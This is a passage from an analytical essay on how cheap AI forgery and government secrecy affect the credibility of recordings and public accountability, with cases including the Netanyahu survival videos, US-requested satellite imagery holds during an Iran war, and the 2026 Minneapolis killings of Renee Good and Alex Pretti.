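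*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reports that Grok also called the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers as proof. The chatbot, which many people take to be neutral, thus repeated the mistake of users who had misread a still.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a clip of himself at the Sataf café in Jerusalem, ordering coffee, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Doubters said that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too.

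Fact-checkers had several ways to test the café clip. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, compared the interior with a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025 and found that the beams and shelves matched. The match alone proves only that the clip shows a real place, because a forger could have given the studio's video to a generator. The café's own pictures of the visit were better evidence because they came from a separate source, and a forger would have needed the owners' help.

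Hany Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no signs of AI in the clip's picture or sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis of Netanyahu's videos, but they established that the date on the café's screen was in 2026. WITNESS gave the clip to three independent teams, and none found significant evidence of manipulation. Some of their tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup. An amateur running the same software would have seen that warning with no explanation, but the experts attributed it to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode explained his smooth skin and the blurred background.

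Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March, this time outdoors among members of the public. Viewers noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, probably because of compression, and X attached a Community Note calling the footage fake. The rule that keeps one political camp from labelling the other's posts did not prevent the note, perhaps because people from opposing camps distrusted Netanyahu.

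On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in a video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said President Trump had asked him to make sure the prime minister was all right. Netanyahu confirmed that he was alive and showed his hands again. A second government was now vouching for him in public, which was strong evidence for anyone who trusted Washington. But an Iranian viewer who thought Israel was faking its leader would have expected the Americans to help, and this video also came from Netanyahu's own account.

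Chowdhury concludes that none of the videos was enough. That is true of the people arguing on X, but it's less clear how many others doubted he was alive. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to Tuquero, a count that would include people mocking or debunking the rumour. Foreign governments and news organisations went on treating him as alive. Netanyahu could prove he was alive to anyone who could reach him, such as a diplomat who could visit or a reporter who could ask him a question, but not to people who could only see him on video and thought he would lie to them. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 15 March that they would kill him if he was still alive, so they either didn't know whether he was or found it useful to pretend they didn't.

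Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that many doubters began with the conclusion. When someone disproved the claim about six fingers, they moved on to the coffee without reconsidering. Hagin asks for evidence in proportion to the claim, so showing that a government account has posted a fake of its own leader takes far more than showing that a random TikTok video is synthetic. A flickering ring is almost no evidence by that standard. However, this standard is more useful to a prime minister than to a bystander, because a video from an unknown account isn't presumed to be real.

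### Witnesses and courts

The person who filmed the soldiers can't call an ambassador. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that realistic AI gives anyone accused of harming civilians an "instant alibi" that requires no evidence, only the claim that nobody can know what is real. Human rights groups now have experts examine their footage before publishing it because they expect somebody to call it fake, but most bystanders don't know that such experts exist.

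The accused may not have to call a genuine recording fake themselves. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that their supporters can do it for them. A general could decline to comment on a clip while thousands of strangers questioned its shadows and uniforms, and he would not have told a lie that anyone could hold against him.

A witness has a better chance of being believed in court, because judges have to reach a decision and can question whoever held the camera. They can also have experts study the original file, which viewers on social media never see. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can delay the trial, force the parties into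 expensive disputes between experts, and reduce the weight the court gives the video. The prosecution also has to pay for laboratory tests to answer a claim he made in one sentence.

If the commander's army recorded its own radio traffic that day, the recording would show whether he gave the order. The prosecution would have to get it from the army.

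## Government control of the evidence others need

An army can refuse to hand over its own recordings. A government can also limit evidence that other people hold, without forging anything. In the earlier example, passing an independent check raised a viewer's confidence in the clip by about 4 points when forgery was rare and 50 when it was easy. If her check is a commercial satellite picture of the square, a government can prevent that gain by persuading the company to withhold the picture. Easy forgery therefore makes this kind of secrecy far more useful to a government with something to hide.

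### A request to the satellite companies

Planet, a San Francisco company, runs more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, and its customers normally get the pictures within hours. Newsrooms relied on commercial satellite pictures in the first week of the war with Iran. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that on 2 March 2026 CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike.

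On 6 March the satellite company Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped supplying images of the region indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily. The hold applied to images dating back to 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. It would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

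The missile strike on the school in Minab came on 28 February, just early enough for reporters to get satellite images. If it had come ten days later, Planet would have withheld its images, first under the two-week delay and then under the indefinite hold.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, is the other big American supplier. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor said it had its own long-standing controls for times of conflict, which can limit who orders new pictures or buys old ones of places where US and allied forces operate. In March, The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Vantor had said it would not delay pictures of Iran for journalists in its news programme. The company also said it had never given newsrooms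 pictures of US or allied forces. CJR found that Vantor's one-off releases from the Gulf stopped within days of the first hold.

The government could have issued an order instead of a request. American satellite operators have needed a licence since 1992, and its terms let officials make a company withhold pictures on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. No administration has formally used it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in detail. When the government updated the law in 2020, it promised that any restriction would cover the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". That promise probably doesn't cover a voluntary arrangement, because there is no order for anyone to challenge. The companies also have a good commercial reason to agree, since the US government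 is their main customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year.

The duration of the limits is harder to establish. In early July the trade publication SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) that Planet had restored its Middle East pictures and opened the archive from the blackout. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July. By November limits were in force, either reimposed or never fully lifted. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* opinion video that described restrictions across much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The title reflects Abdel-Ghani's interpretation of the motive, which the US government disputes. Some pictures do become public, including one in the article that Planet took of a Saudi airport on 18 September.

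On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that satellite companies were still limiting access, and that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Supporters want tighter control over what the companies sell worldwide.

### The case for withholding

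The security argument is serious. Iran was firing missiles and drones at American bases, and daily satellite pictures can help an attacker plan a second strike by showing what the first one destroyed, which radars still stand and where the aircraft are now parked. Planet's customers include newsrooms, insurers and commodity traders, and the company can't control where a picture goes after someone downloads it. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran might be getting commercial images through other adversaries of the United States. If a picture could help to kill a crew at a radar station, preventing that is worth delaying a news story.

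Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that nobody wants adversaries to use commercial pictures for targeting. He thought the two-week delay had already solved that problem, and guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. But he may underrate old pictures. A fuel tank doesn't move, so a two-week-old picture still shows an attacker where it is and whether an earlier missile hit it.

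The argument is much stronger for some pictures than for others. Iran can see a school on its own soil without an American satellite, and a picture of the school reveals nothing about an American base unless US troops are nearby. The limits also reached places in Gaza and Lebanon where the United States has no official military presence.

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and several outlets reported that Russia had given Iran targeting data and China had given it images. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. In September *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (SatNews, 2026) reported further Russian help. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US government's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of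 the same areas. Withholding American companies' images therefore only partially protects the bases, while newsrooms that depend on those companies lose nearly all their satellite images of the area.

A rule that withheld only recent pictures of American and allied positions would have met most of the security need. Nobody in government has publicly explained why that wasn't enough. The National Security Council didn't respond to CJR's questions, and the Pentagon told Reuters that it doesn't comment on intelligence matters.

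Limits like these predate the current AI boom. Planet and Maxar withheld satellite images of Gaza in 2023. In 2024, Ukraine agreed with satellite companies to keep images of its territory from helping Russia, which few people would call a cover-up. In 2025, the Trump administration temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified satellite images the United States had bought.

### What investigators had left

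Reporters turned to other sources of satellite images. CJR describes newsrooms buying them from Airbus, the European manufacturer, for a few hundred dollars each, and others using resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Many used Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, which publishes its images for free. *The New York Times* used them to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal. Bellingcat mapped damage with radar data from the programme's Sentinel-1 satellites, which can see through cloud and smoke.

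The free images from Sentinel-2 are much coarser. Each pixel covers about ten metres of ground, so they can show that a large building has gone but not the marks that experts read as detonation points at Minab. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that delays in releasing images mainly affect how certain investigators can be early on. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because people are still arguing over what happened. By the time a withheld image is released, a government's version of events may have been the only one available for months.

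The delays also spread to Copernicus. On 26 May the United States asked the EU to hold back its pictures of the Gulf for 24 hours, and the EU agreed in a decision dated 13 July, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it void without explanation. In late October Bellingcat reported that pictures of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March. A week later the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures", as AFP reported in *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A spokesperson said the measures protected European interests and that such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise, but would not confirm which places they covered.

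A day's delay is mild and may well be the right balance between safety and openness. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a reporter who found no new picture of Gaza City could not tell whether the satellite had not taken one or the EU was withholding it.

Governments on both sides of the war were also cutting off pictures from the ground. Michigan Public (2026) describes investigators who had little video from Iran because of its internet blackout, then lost the satellite pictures they would normally compare it with. Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Each government was removing a source that investigators needed to check the other sources.

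While the military was investigating the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." Open-source work does have limits. Outside investigators couldn't establish why the school was on a target list and had reached conflicting conclusions about the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital. But they identified the missile correctly while the president was blaming Iran. Hegseth's remark would be more persuasive if the military had published its own findings.

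A company can damage shared reference material without any government's help. Google did so with its short-lived image generator for Google Earth, which *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) lists among the pressures on visual investigators. Investigators who opened Google Earth could still rely on its real images, but people who saw only a screenshot in someone's post could be misled, because the program could now also generate a false view of a real place. Publishing coordinates so that sceptics can check a location works only while both sides trust the map.

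### Officials who alter pictures

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, under arrest after a protest in Minnesota. Somebody had altered it to show her crying and to darken her skin. Several news organisations exposed the change, but by then millions of people had seen the picture on X, according to Poynter (2026), a journalism institute. The administration defended the post. Reporters could quickly compare the two versions because Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted the unaltered photograph earlier that day. If the government had released only the altered version, Armstrong would have had to rely on her own word, witnesses and detection software whose reliability is disputed.

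In Data & Society's *When AI-Altered Media Becomes a Due Process Crisis*, Nicholas Stewart, who runs a criminal justice reform group, connects the case to the killing of two people by federal agents in Minneapolis that month. He argues that lethal force and altered arrest pictures come from the same failure, in which the state can both use force and shape the record of it. Because people tend to treat pictures on official accounts as fact, he worries that an altered one could influence a prosecutor's charging decision or a judge's view of bail before a defence lawyer has seen any evidence. He wants agencies to disclose every material alteration, keep the original for the courts, and submit to independent investigation whenever federal officers kill someone.

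Stewart doesn't show that the altered picture influenced any decision in Armstrong's case. Judges can also demand the original, which most viewers on X will never see. His argument is stronger for the period before a trial, or for cases that never go to trial, when the official account may be the only one with pictures.

Officials can also mislead people by accident. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah promoted a "much clearer" image of the suspect, then conceded that AI seemed to have altered it. An AI tool that sharpens a blurry face adds details the camera never captured, so the public could have ended up looking for the wrong man.

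A government that posts altered pictures also makes its genuine ones harder to believe. When President Trump published a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated to treat it as real, partly because of earlier AI-made posts, and detection tools helped little. The government had lowered *t*, the public's estimate of its honesty, so people will give its assurances less weight. This will do the most harm in an emergency, when officials need people to believe a genuine picture immediately.

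### Deepfakes as an instrument of policy

Some governments also make synthetic media to influence people abroad. In autumn 2025 Citizen Lab researchers found that an Israeli-backed campaign had used AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. One video appeared to show an explosion at the gate of Tehran's Evin prison on 23 June 2025. Israel did bomb the prison that day, but the video was fake, and some news organisations published it as genuine. Anyone who wants to deny what happened at the prison can now point to the fake video.

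Democracies have long used deception in war. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army in south-east England, with inflatable tanks and false radio traffic. The laws of war permit such ruses. A deepfaked order that led an enemy unit to abandon a position could save lives on both sides. The Intercept reported in 2023 that US Special Operations Command wanted deepfake tools for its influence operations.

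*Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 CSIS paper by Daniel Byman and two co-authors, urges extreme caution but does not rule the practice out. It suggests that officials from several agencies review each proposal and consider whether the fake would work, who would see it, whom it might harm and whether anyone could trace it to the government. The US government already uses a similar process to decide whether to disclose software flaws it finds or keep them for spying.

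CSIS's own 2024 brief, *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, gives two reasons to doubt the benefits. It found that AI had spread less in campaigns built on false stories, because misleading edits and old footage with new captions still worked well, so a government would risk exposure for a modest gain. The harm can also fall on the government's own side. The brief cites research showing that Russia's AI deceptions had made Ukrainians significantly more sceptical of everything they saw online, true or false.

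Much depends on whether a fake can be kept to its target. A fake order sent over one enemy unit's radio may never reach the public, but a video meant to start an uprising has to spread to work, so journalists, allies and voters at home will see it too. Such a video also helps the target government dismiss real evidence. An Iranian official can respond to a genuine video of police shooting protesters by saying, truthfully, that Israel has been caught making fakes about Iran.

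Even a review process as careful as Byman's would take place in secret. Citizens would know that their government sometimes forged recordings, but not which ones.

### Showing part of a secret

Governments also shape the record through selective declassification, releasing some of the secret material on a question and keeping the rest hidden. The released material may be entirely authentic, and outsiders may even be able to prove that, but they usually can't see how the government chose what to release.

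Suppose an agency has ten intercepted calls that bear on whether a foreign army ordered an attack. In this invented example, each call independently has a 60% chance of sounding incriminating if the army ordered the attack and a 30% chance if it didn't, because soldiers talk loosely. A listener who starts with a 20% estimate that the army ordered it, then hears one incriminating call picked at random, should raise that estimate to 33%. But if the agency searched all ten calls for the most incriminating one, its chance of finding at least one incriminating call was over 99.9% if the army ordered the attack and about 97% if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The listener should then stay at about 20%, even if the recording is authentic. If the agency released all ten calls and six were incriminating, the listener's estimate could rise to 63%.

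In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States played intercepted recordings of the pilot to the UN Security Council. The tapes were genuine, but days later the State Department issued a revised transcript in which he reported firing bursts from his cannon before launching the missiles, a detail relevant to the Soviet claim that he had tried to warn the crew. Washington attributed the change to closer study of the tape. Listeners at the UN could not have found the omission because only the governments involved had the recordings. Colin Powell's audience in 2003 also lacked the evidence to check his description of Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories.

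Pictures are easier to test than voices, even when an enemy supplies them. During the war, Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite images of damage to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* located 128 of them and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 imagery. The *Post* counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Iran had reason to publish its hits and omit its misses, so its images could not show how accurate its missiles were. But reporters could confirm that particular buildings were gone by checking images Iran had not made. In older Planet images, the *Post* also found ten damaged structures that did not appear in the Iranian ones.

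Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States declassified an unusual amount of intelligence. On 3 February the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors, as a pretext for war. When an Associated Press reporter asked for the evidence, Price replied that he had just given it. Outsiders had no way to test the claim. About two weeks later, separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos ordering an emergency evacuation, and the files' metadata showed that the videos had been recorded two days earlier. This was consistent with the American warning but did not prove that Russia had planned the fake attack Price described.

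Washington's claim that Russia was massing troops was much easier to test, because Maxar (now Vantor) was publishing satellite pictures of the camps and tanks.

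## Effects on holding governments to account

Maxar's satellite images let outsiders check what the US government said about Russian troops. Such checks restrain a government only if someone can make it answer for the results. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament, in which the actor must explain itself and the forum can question, judge and sanction it. A police chief who posts a video defending his officers has explained himself, but the video doesn't make him accountable to viewers, who can't question him or act on a bad answer.

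Bovens's model of accountability starts with an actor informing the forum that judges it. When officials lie about a killing or say nothing, accountability takes more steps. Someone has to record the killing, someone has to check the recording, the finding has to become public, officials have to answer it, and a sanction has to follow. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five would succeed about one time in three. If the recording step always succeeded, that would rise only to about two in five.

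In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch the agencies it creates. In "police patrols", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what the agency does, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols waste time where nothing is wrong and miss most problems, while complainants do much of the searching for free.

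Legislators who inspect an agency themselves can at least ask to see its files. Someone who complains about an agency usually has no such right, and the agency holds the records. If legislators can't tell whether a complaint is real, they have little reason to spend much time on it. Oversight that relies on complaints therefore needs evidence that outsiders can establish for themselves, and for violence by officials that often means a bystander's video. Easy forgery adds false complaints and makes true ones harder to prove.

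### Two killings in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, as she was leaving a protest in Minneapolis against the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Federal officials said the officer had acted in self-defence. On 24 January federal officers in the same city killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse at a veterans' hospital. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, portrayed him as a domestic terrorist who had violently resisted.

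Bystanders filmed the shootings of both Good and Pretti. In Good's case, masked officers ordered her out of her car and she started to pull forward. An officer in front of the car fired at the windshield, then twice more from about an arm's length outside the open driver's window, according to the analysis described in ABC News' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026). People can reasonably argue about the first shot, but the other two are much harder to defend because by then he was beside the car.

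The Pretti videos contradicted the government more directly. Pretti had brought a gun, but the footage shows only a phone in his hand, and no video has emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking anyone, as Associated Press' *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026) reports. Newsrooms that went through the clips frame by frame found that an officer had taken the gun from Pretti's waistband moments before the first shot.

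The videos were recorded, checked and published within about a day. Officials mostly argued about what the videos showed and did not call them fake, so the newsrooms could concentrate on interpreting them.

Quinnipiac University polled American voters after each killing. After Good's, 82% said they had seen a video of it, and 53% thought the shooting was unjustified, while 35% thought it was justified. Roughly nine in ten Democrats thought it was unjustified, and three in four Republicans thought it was justified. After Pretti's death, 62% called the shooting unjustified and 22% justified. The clearer footage may explain the larger majority, but by then voters had also seen an earlier disputed killing and heard a disputed official account.

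### Faces and phones that AI made up

Synthetic media appeared in both cases, mostly from people angry about the killings. The officer who shot Good wore a mask, so users asked Grok and other tools to remove it. The tools generated made-up faces, and people attached the name Steve Grove to one of them. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri both have that name, and both faced accusations. Reporters found the officer's real name, Jonathan Ross, in court records after officials mentioned that a car had dragged him the previous June.

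After Pretti's death, an AI-sharpened version of a blurry frame spread widely. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the image, in which one officer has no head, on the Senate floor in a speech condemning the killing. His office said it regretted the mistake. The error matters even though the real footage was available and just as damning, because Pretti's case depended on whether he was holding a phone or a gun, and software that fills in a blurry hand may draw either one.

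The White House had published a doctored photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong two days before Pretti died, so people already had a recent reason to doubt the official account of his death.

None of these images changed what the public could establish about the shootings, but they hurt bystanders and gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the critics something true to cite. The effects would have been worse for a shooting recorded only in one blurry clip, because people might have remembered the sharpened version and there would have been no other evidence to correct it.

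### Evidence the state could not get

Officials made some concessions. A few days after Pretti's death, the border agency's first report to Congress said that an agent had shouted that Pretti had a gun and that two officers fired about five seconds later. It did not say that he had drawn the gun. The administration also replaced the Border Patrol commander leading operations in the city. The Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation into Pretti's killing, though it had said it saw no basis for one into Good's.

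Minnesota wanted to conduct its own investigation. The state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which normally examines fatal shootings by police, said the FBI had first agreed to work with it on Good's death and then excluded it. In March Minnesota sued for the evidence. WPLG's *Feds turn over evidence in Renee Good and Alex Pretti killings* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors began to hand it over in July, and that the first material included body-camera video and hard drives containing statements. The county attorney, Mary Moriarty, expected to receive everything.

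The transfers stopped soon afterwards. Moriarty said that on 10 September the US Attorney's Office told her they were on hold indefinitely "in light of challenges with D.C.". According to ABC News, the state still lacks recordings of key interviews and the phones of the officers involved in both shootings, and federal authorities also have Good's clothing. Ross was filming on his phone when he shot Good, and a conservative news site published the clip within days. The public has therefore seen part of what is on a phone that state investigators have not had.

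The Justice Department argues that it may decline to share the evidence. It says its rules for answering requests for records, known as the *Touhy* regulations, apply only when formal legal proceedings are under way, which they were not when Minnesota asked. But state prosecutors want the evidence so that they can decide whether to bring a case. The administration has also suggested that they have no jurisdiction over federal officers.

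By late October nobody had filed criminal charges over either death. Pretti's parents had learned that he was dead from an Associated Press reporter. The US attorney for Minnesota met them in July but would not give them even basic information about the status of the federal investigation. In Bovens's terms, they could ask questions, but the actor had no duty to answer. They now accuse the Justice Department of breaking a federal victims' rights law (Edwards and Wild, 2026, *Alex Pretti's family say they have no answers*). Good's family filed two civil suits on 1 October (Wild and Riess, 2026, *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*), and their claims include wrongful death (Associated Press, 2026, *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*).

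Voters have also had a say, by electing the county attorney who will probably decide whether to charge the officers. Cedrick Frazier won in November by about 8,300 votes out of more than 500,000, according to MPR News' *Frazier narrowly defeats Folk in race for Hennepin County attorney* (2026). *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms* (Sledge, 2026) describes his yard signs, which read "PROSECUTE ICE". The result is a poor measure of what voters thought about the killings, because his opponent, the former federal prosecutor Anders Folk, also promised to make the right decision on charges, and Frazier campaigned on gun violence and youth crime as well. Frazier would not say that he will charge anyone, because doing so could get him removed from the case. If he charges the officers, they can ask to move the trial to federal court and claim immunity for acts that were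 reasonably necessary to their duties.

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, murdered George Floyd. The first police statement described a medical incident, but a 17-year-old's phone video showed what had happened. Prosecutors charged Chauvin within four days, and a jury convicted him the following spring. Bystanders filmed the 2026 killings from more angles, and newsrooms analysed them more thoroughly, but nobody has faced a court. In 2020 the state investigators could get the city's evidence, and nobody disputed their jurisdiction. Image generators improved between the two cases, but that is not why the outcomes differed.

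### Taking officials at their word

Rini's fear that recordings will stop disciplining what people say applies directly to government. If the public can't rely on a clip, it has to choose between the official account and the word of whoever contradicts it. Barber (2023) shares the worry in *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*. He separates the harm a deepfake does to the person it shows from the damage deepfakes in general do to trust in authentic recordings. He thinks the second is the larger long-term danger for democracy, since scepticism protects people against individual fakes but makes genuine recordings less useful.

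The Minneapolis videos show how much can depend on genuine recordings. Without them, the public would have had only Noem's description of Pretti and that of protesters, whom many of the government's supporters would not have believed. State investigators could not have resolved the dispute, because they didn't have the evidence either.

But the videos still worked as evidence, even though anyone could already make a convincing fake for a few dollars, partly because there were so many cameras. In the earlier example of cheap forgery, a viewer who saw one clip was only 43% sure that soldiers had fired on a crowd. If four people had each filmed the shooting separately, and each clip was as strong evidence as the first, she would be 95% sure, about as sure as a single clip made her when forgery was rare. One forger could make all four clips, but in Minneapolis reporters could find the people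 who had filmed, and anyone who invented a shooting on a busy street would have had to explain why nobody else there saw it.

The pessimists' argument is therefore much stronger when only one camera records a killing and no crowd is present. At Minab the most important clip came from a party to the war, and reporters needed satellite pictures to support it. If a migrant is shot on a rural road at night, the only footage may be a clip from a relative's phone, with no newsroom nearby. The Minneapolis case is not evidence of how such a clip would be received.

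### The catch-22

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, makes a different objection to the pessimistic view, which he takes to be that deepfakes will harm democratic procedures, chiefly elections. He argues that they haven't. Deepfakes have done obvious and serious harm to women whom forgers put into pornography, so the technology clearly works, but he finds almost no measurable effect on votes. For example, in 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign published fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republicans dislike, but DeSantis dropped out half a year later and endorsed Trump.

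A pessimist can answer that the fakes weren't good enough yet, but Cavedon-Taylor replies that in 2019 cloned voices were good enough to get an employee of a British energy firm to send $243,000 to fraudsters. A video also doesn't have to be perfect to fool someone who glances at it on a phone. A lurid fake can damage a candidate even among people who know it is fake, by making them associate the candidate with the act.

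He therefore looks for the explanation in politics. Voters already expect spin and lies, and their beliefs often depend more on their friends than on the evidence, so they dismiss suspicious clips, which gives forgers little reason to make them. He compares deepfakes to one more pollutant in an already contaminated environment.

This leads to a catch-22 for a country whose politicians lie. If penalties for lying and better fact-checking cleaned up its politics and voters began to believe what they heard, a deepfake would do more harm, because people would now take apparent evidence seriously. If the country leaves its politics alone, deepfakes stay weak but the lying goes on. Cavedon-Taylor concludes that deepfakes are a *pro tanto* reason against reform, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He presents this as a possibility to prepare for and makes no prediction.

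Cavedon-Taylor's objection to the pessimists is about elections, but the harm in Minneapolis was that the public lost its ability to find out how Pretti died, which could happen without a deepfake swinging a vote. He himself says that recordings are the central means by which people hold politicians accountable, and he rejects the hopeful idea that everyone could simply learn to ignore them. Rini agrees with him on that point.

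The polls also only partly fit his picture of voters. Voters split along party lines over Good after four in five had seen a video, as he would expect of people who form beliefs to suit their side. But the public turned against the official account of Pretti's death by nearly three to one, which would not have happened if people ignored evidence.

The catch-22 depends on one causal step, that voters who trust politicians more will also trust stray clips more. Cavedon-Taylor calls this step plausible but offers no evidence for it. It fits badly with how people judge sources, since someone can trust a ministry that has earned it and still distrust an anonymous account on X. A ministry with a reputation for honesty can also discredit a fake by denying it. Cavedon-Taylor replies to this last point that if a believable video showed a politician committing a crime, people would be right to investigate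 however honest the politician was. That seems correct, but it is a reason to have somebody able to investigate, not a reason to keep politics dishonest.

His argument fits fakes published by officials very well. Some people trusted the doctored picture of Armstrong because it came from the White House. If reforms made official accounts more believable, an altered picture on one of them would mislead more people. Any reform meant to increase public trust in official recordings therefore also needs a way to catch officials who tamper with them.

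### Secrecy, distrust and the excuse to censor

Other sceptics say governments avoided accountability by hiding evidence long before generative AI existed. In October 2014 a Chicago police officer shot Laquan McDonald, who was 17. Police said he had threatened officers with a knife. The city withheld the dashboard-camera video for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release. The video showed him walking away, and prosecutors charged the officer with murder the day it came out.

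Good's and Pretti's cases support this group best. Investigators lack phones and interview recordings for reasons unrelated to forgery. Distrust also came before forgery. Minnesota said it did not trust the federal government to investigate itself, and Republicans and Democrats disagreed about a video that both accepted as genuine. Still, secrecy and forgery are hard to separate, because bystander video matters most when officials withhold their own. The Chicago police kept their video from the public for over a year, and the public had no footage of its own. A decade later a bystander might have filmed the shooting, but the clip would be easier to dismiss because forgery is cheap.

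Barber also warns that governments could use panic about deepfakes to justify suppressing speech. He rejects the simplest policy, which is to remove all deepfakes because they are false by definition. Some deepfakes are satire, such as those of Bruno Sartori in Brazil, who fears that the politicians he mocks would gladly treat his work like malicious fakes. Removal would probably have to be automated, and if software can no longer recognise a fake, the censor has to judge by whether the scene seems likely, so a picture of a leader taking a bribe would look fake to the leader's supporters.

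In the Minneapolis case, an automatic ban on AI-altered pictures would have caught the invented faces and Durbin's image, but it would also have put genuine clips at risk, since detectors make mistakes. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings and bystanders posted eight clips of a shooting, it would have about a one in three chance of removing at least one. If there were only one clip, a wrong flag could remove all the evidence.

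The government has not so far needed deepfakes as an excuse to discourage filming, because officials who want less of it will use whatever reason is available. In July 2025, Noem described videotaping officers on operations as a form of violence against them, citing their safety. This fits Barber's conclusion that deepfakes pose real dangers to free expression but no new kind of problem, because those dangers are already familiar from other kinds of speech.

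### Who checks the substitutes

If citizens can't check a recording themselves, someone with better access could do it for them, but whoever does so would also need to be checked.

Legislators have the strongest formal claim to see the government's evidence. Congress received the border agency's report on Pretti within days, and what the report left out undermined Noem's account. Committees can also compel testimony, but the majority party, which is often the president's, decides whether to use that power. Legislators usually can't repeat the secret material they see, so voters have to rely on their representatives' judgement of it as well as on the government's word. However, agreement between members of rival parties who have read the same file is quite good evidence.

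Courts do better here because they hear both sides, publish their reasons and face appeals. On the night Pretti died, a federal judge ordered the government not to destroy or alter evidence, though he later lifted the order. The suits by Good's family may be more useful. If they survive the government's attempts to dismiss them, the family's lawyers can demand documents and question officials under oath, which would avoid the circular problem prosecutors face. But courts are slow and need somebody to bring a case. The families in Minneapolis had lawyers and national attention, which the relatives of most people killed by officials never get. Civil suits also lead to damages rather than prison.

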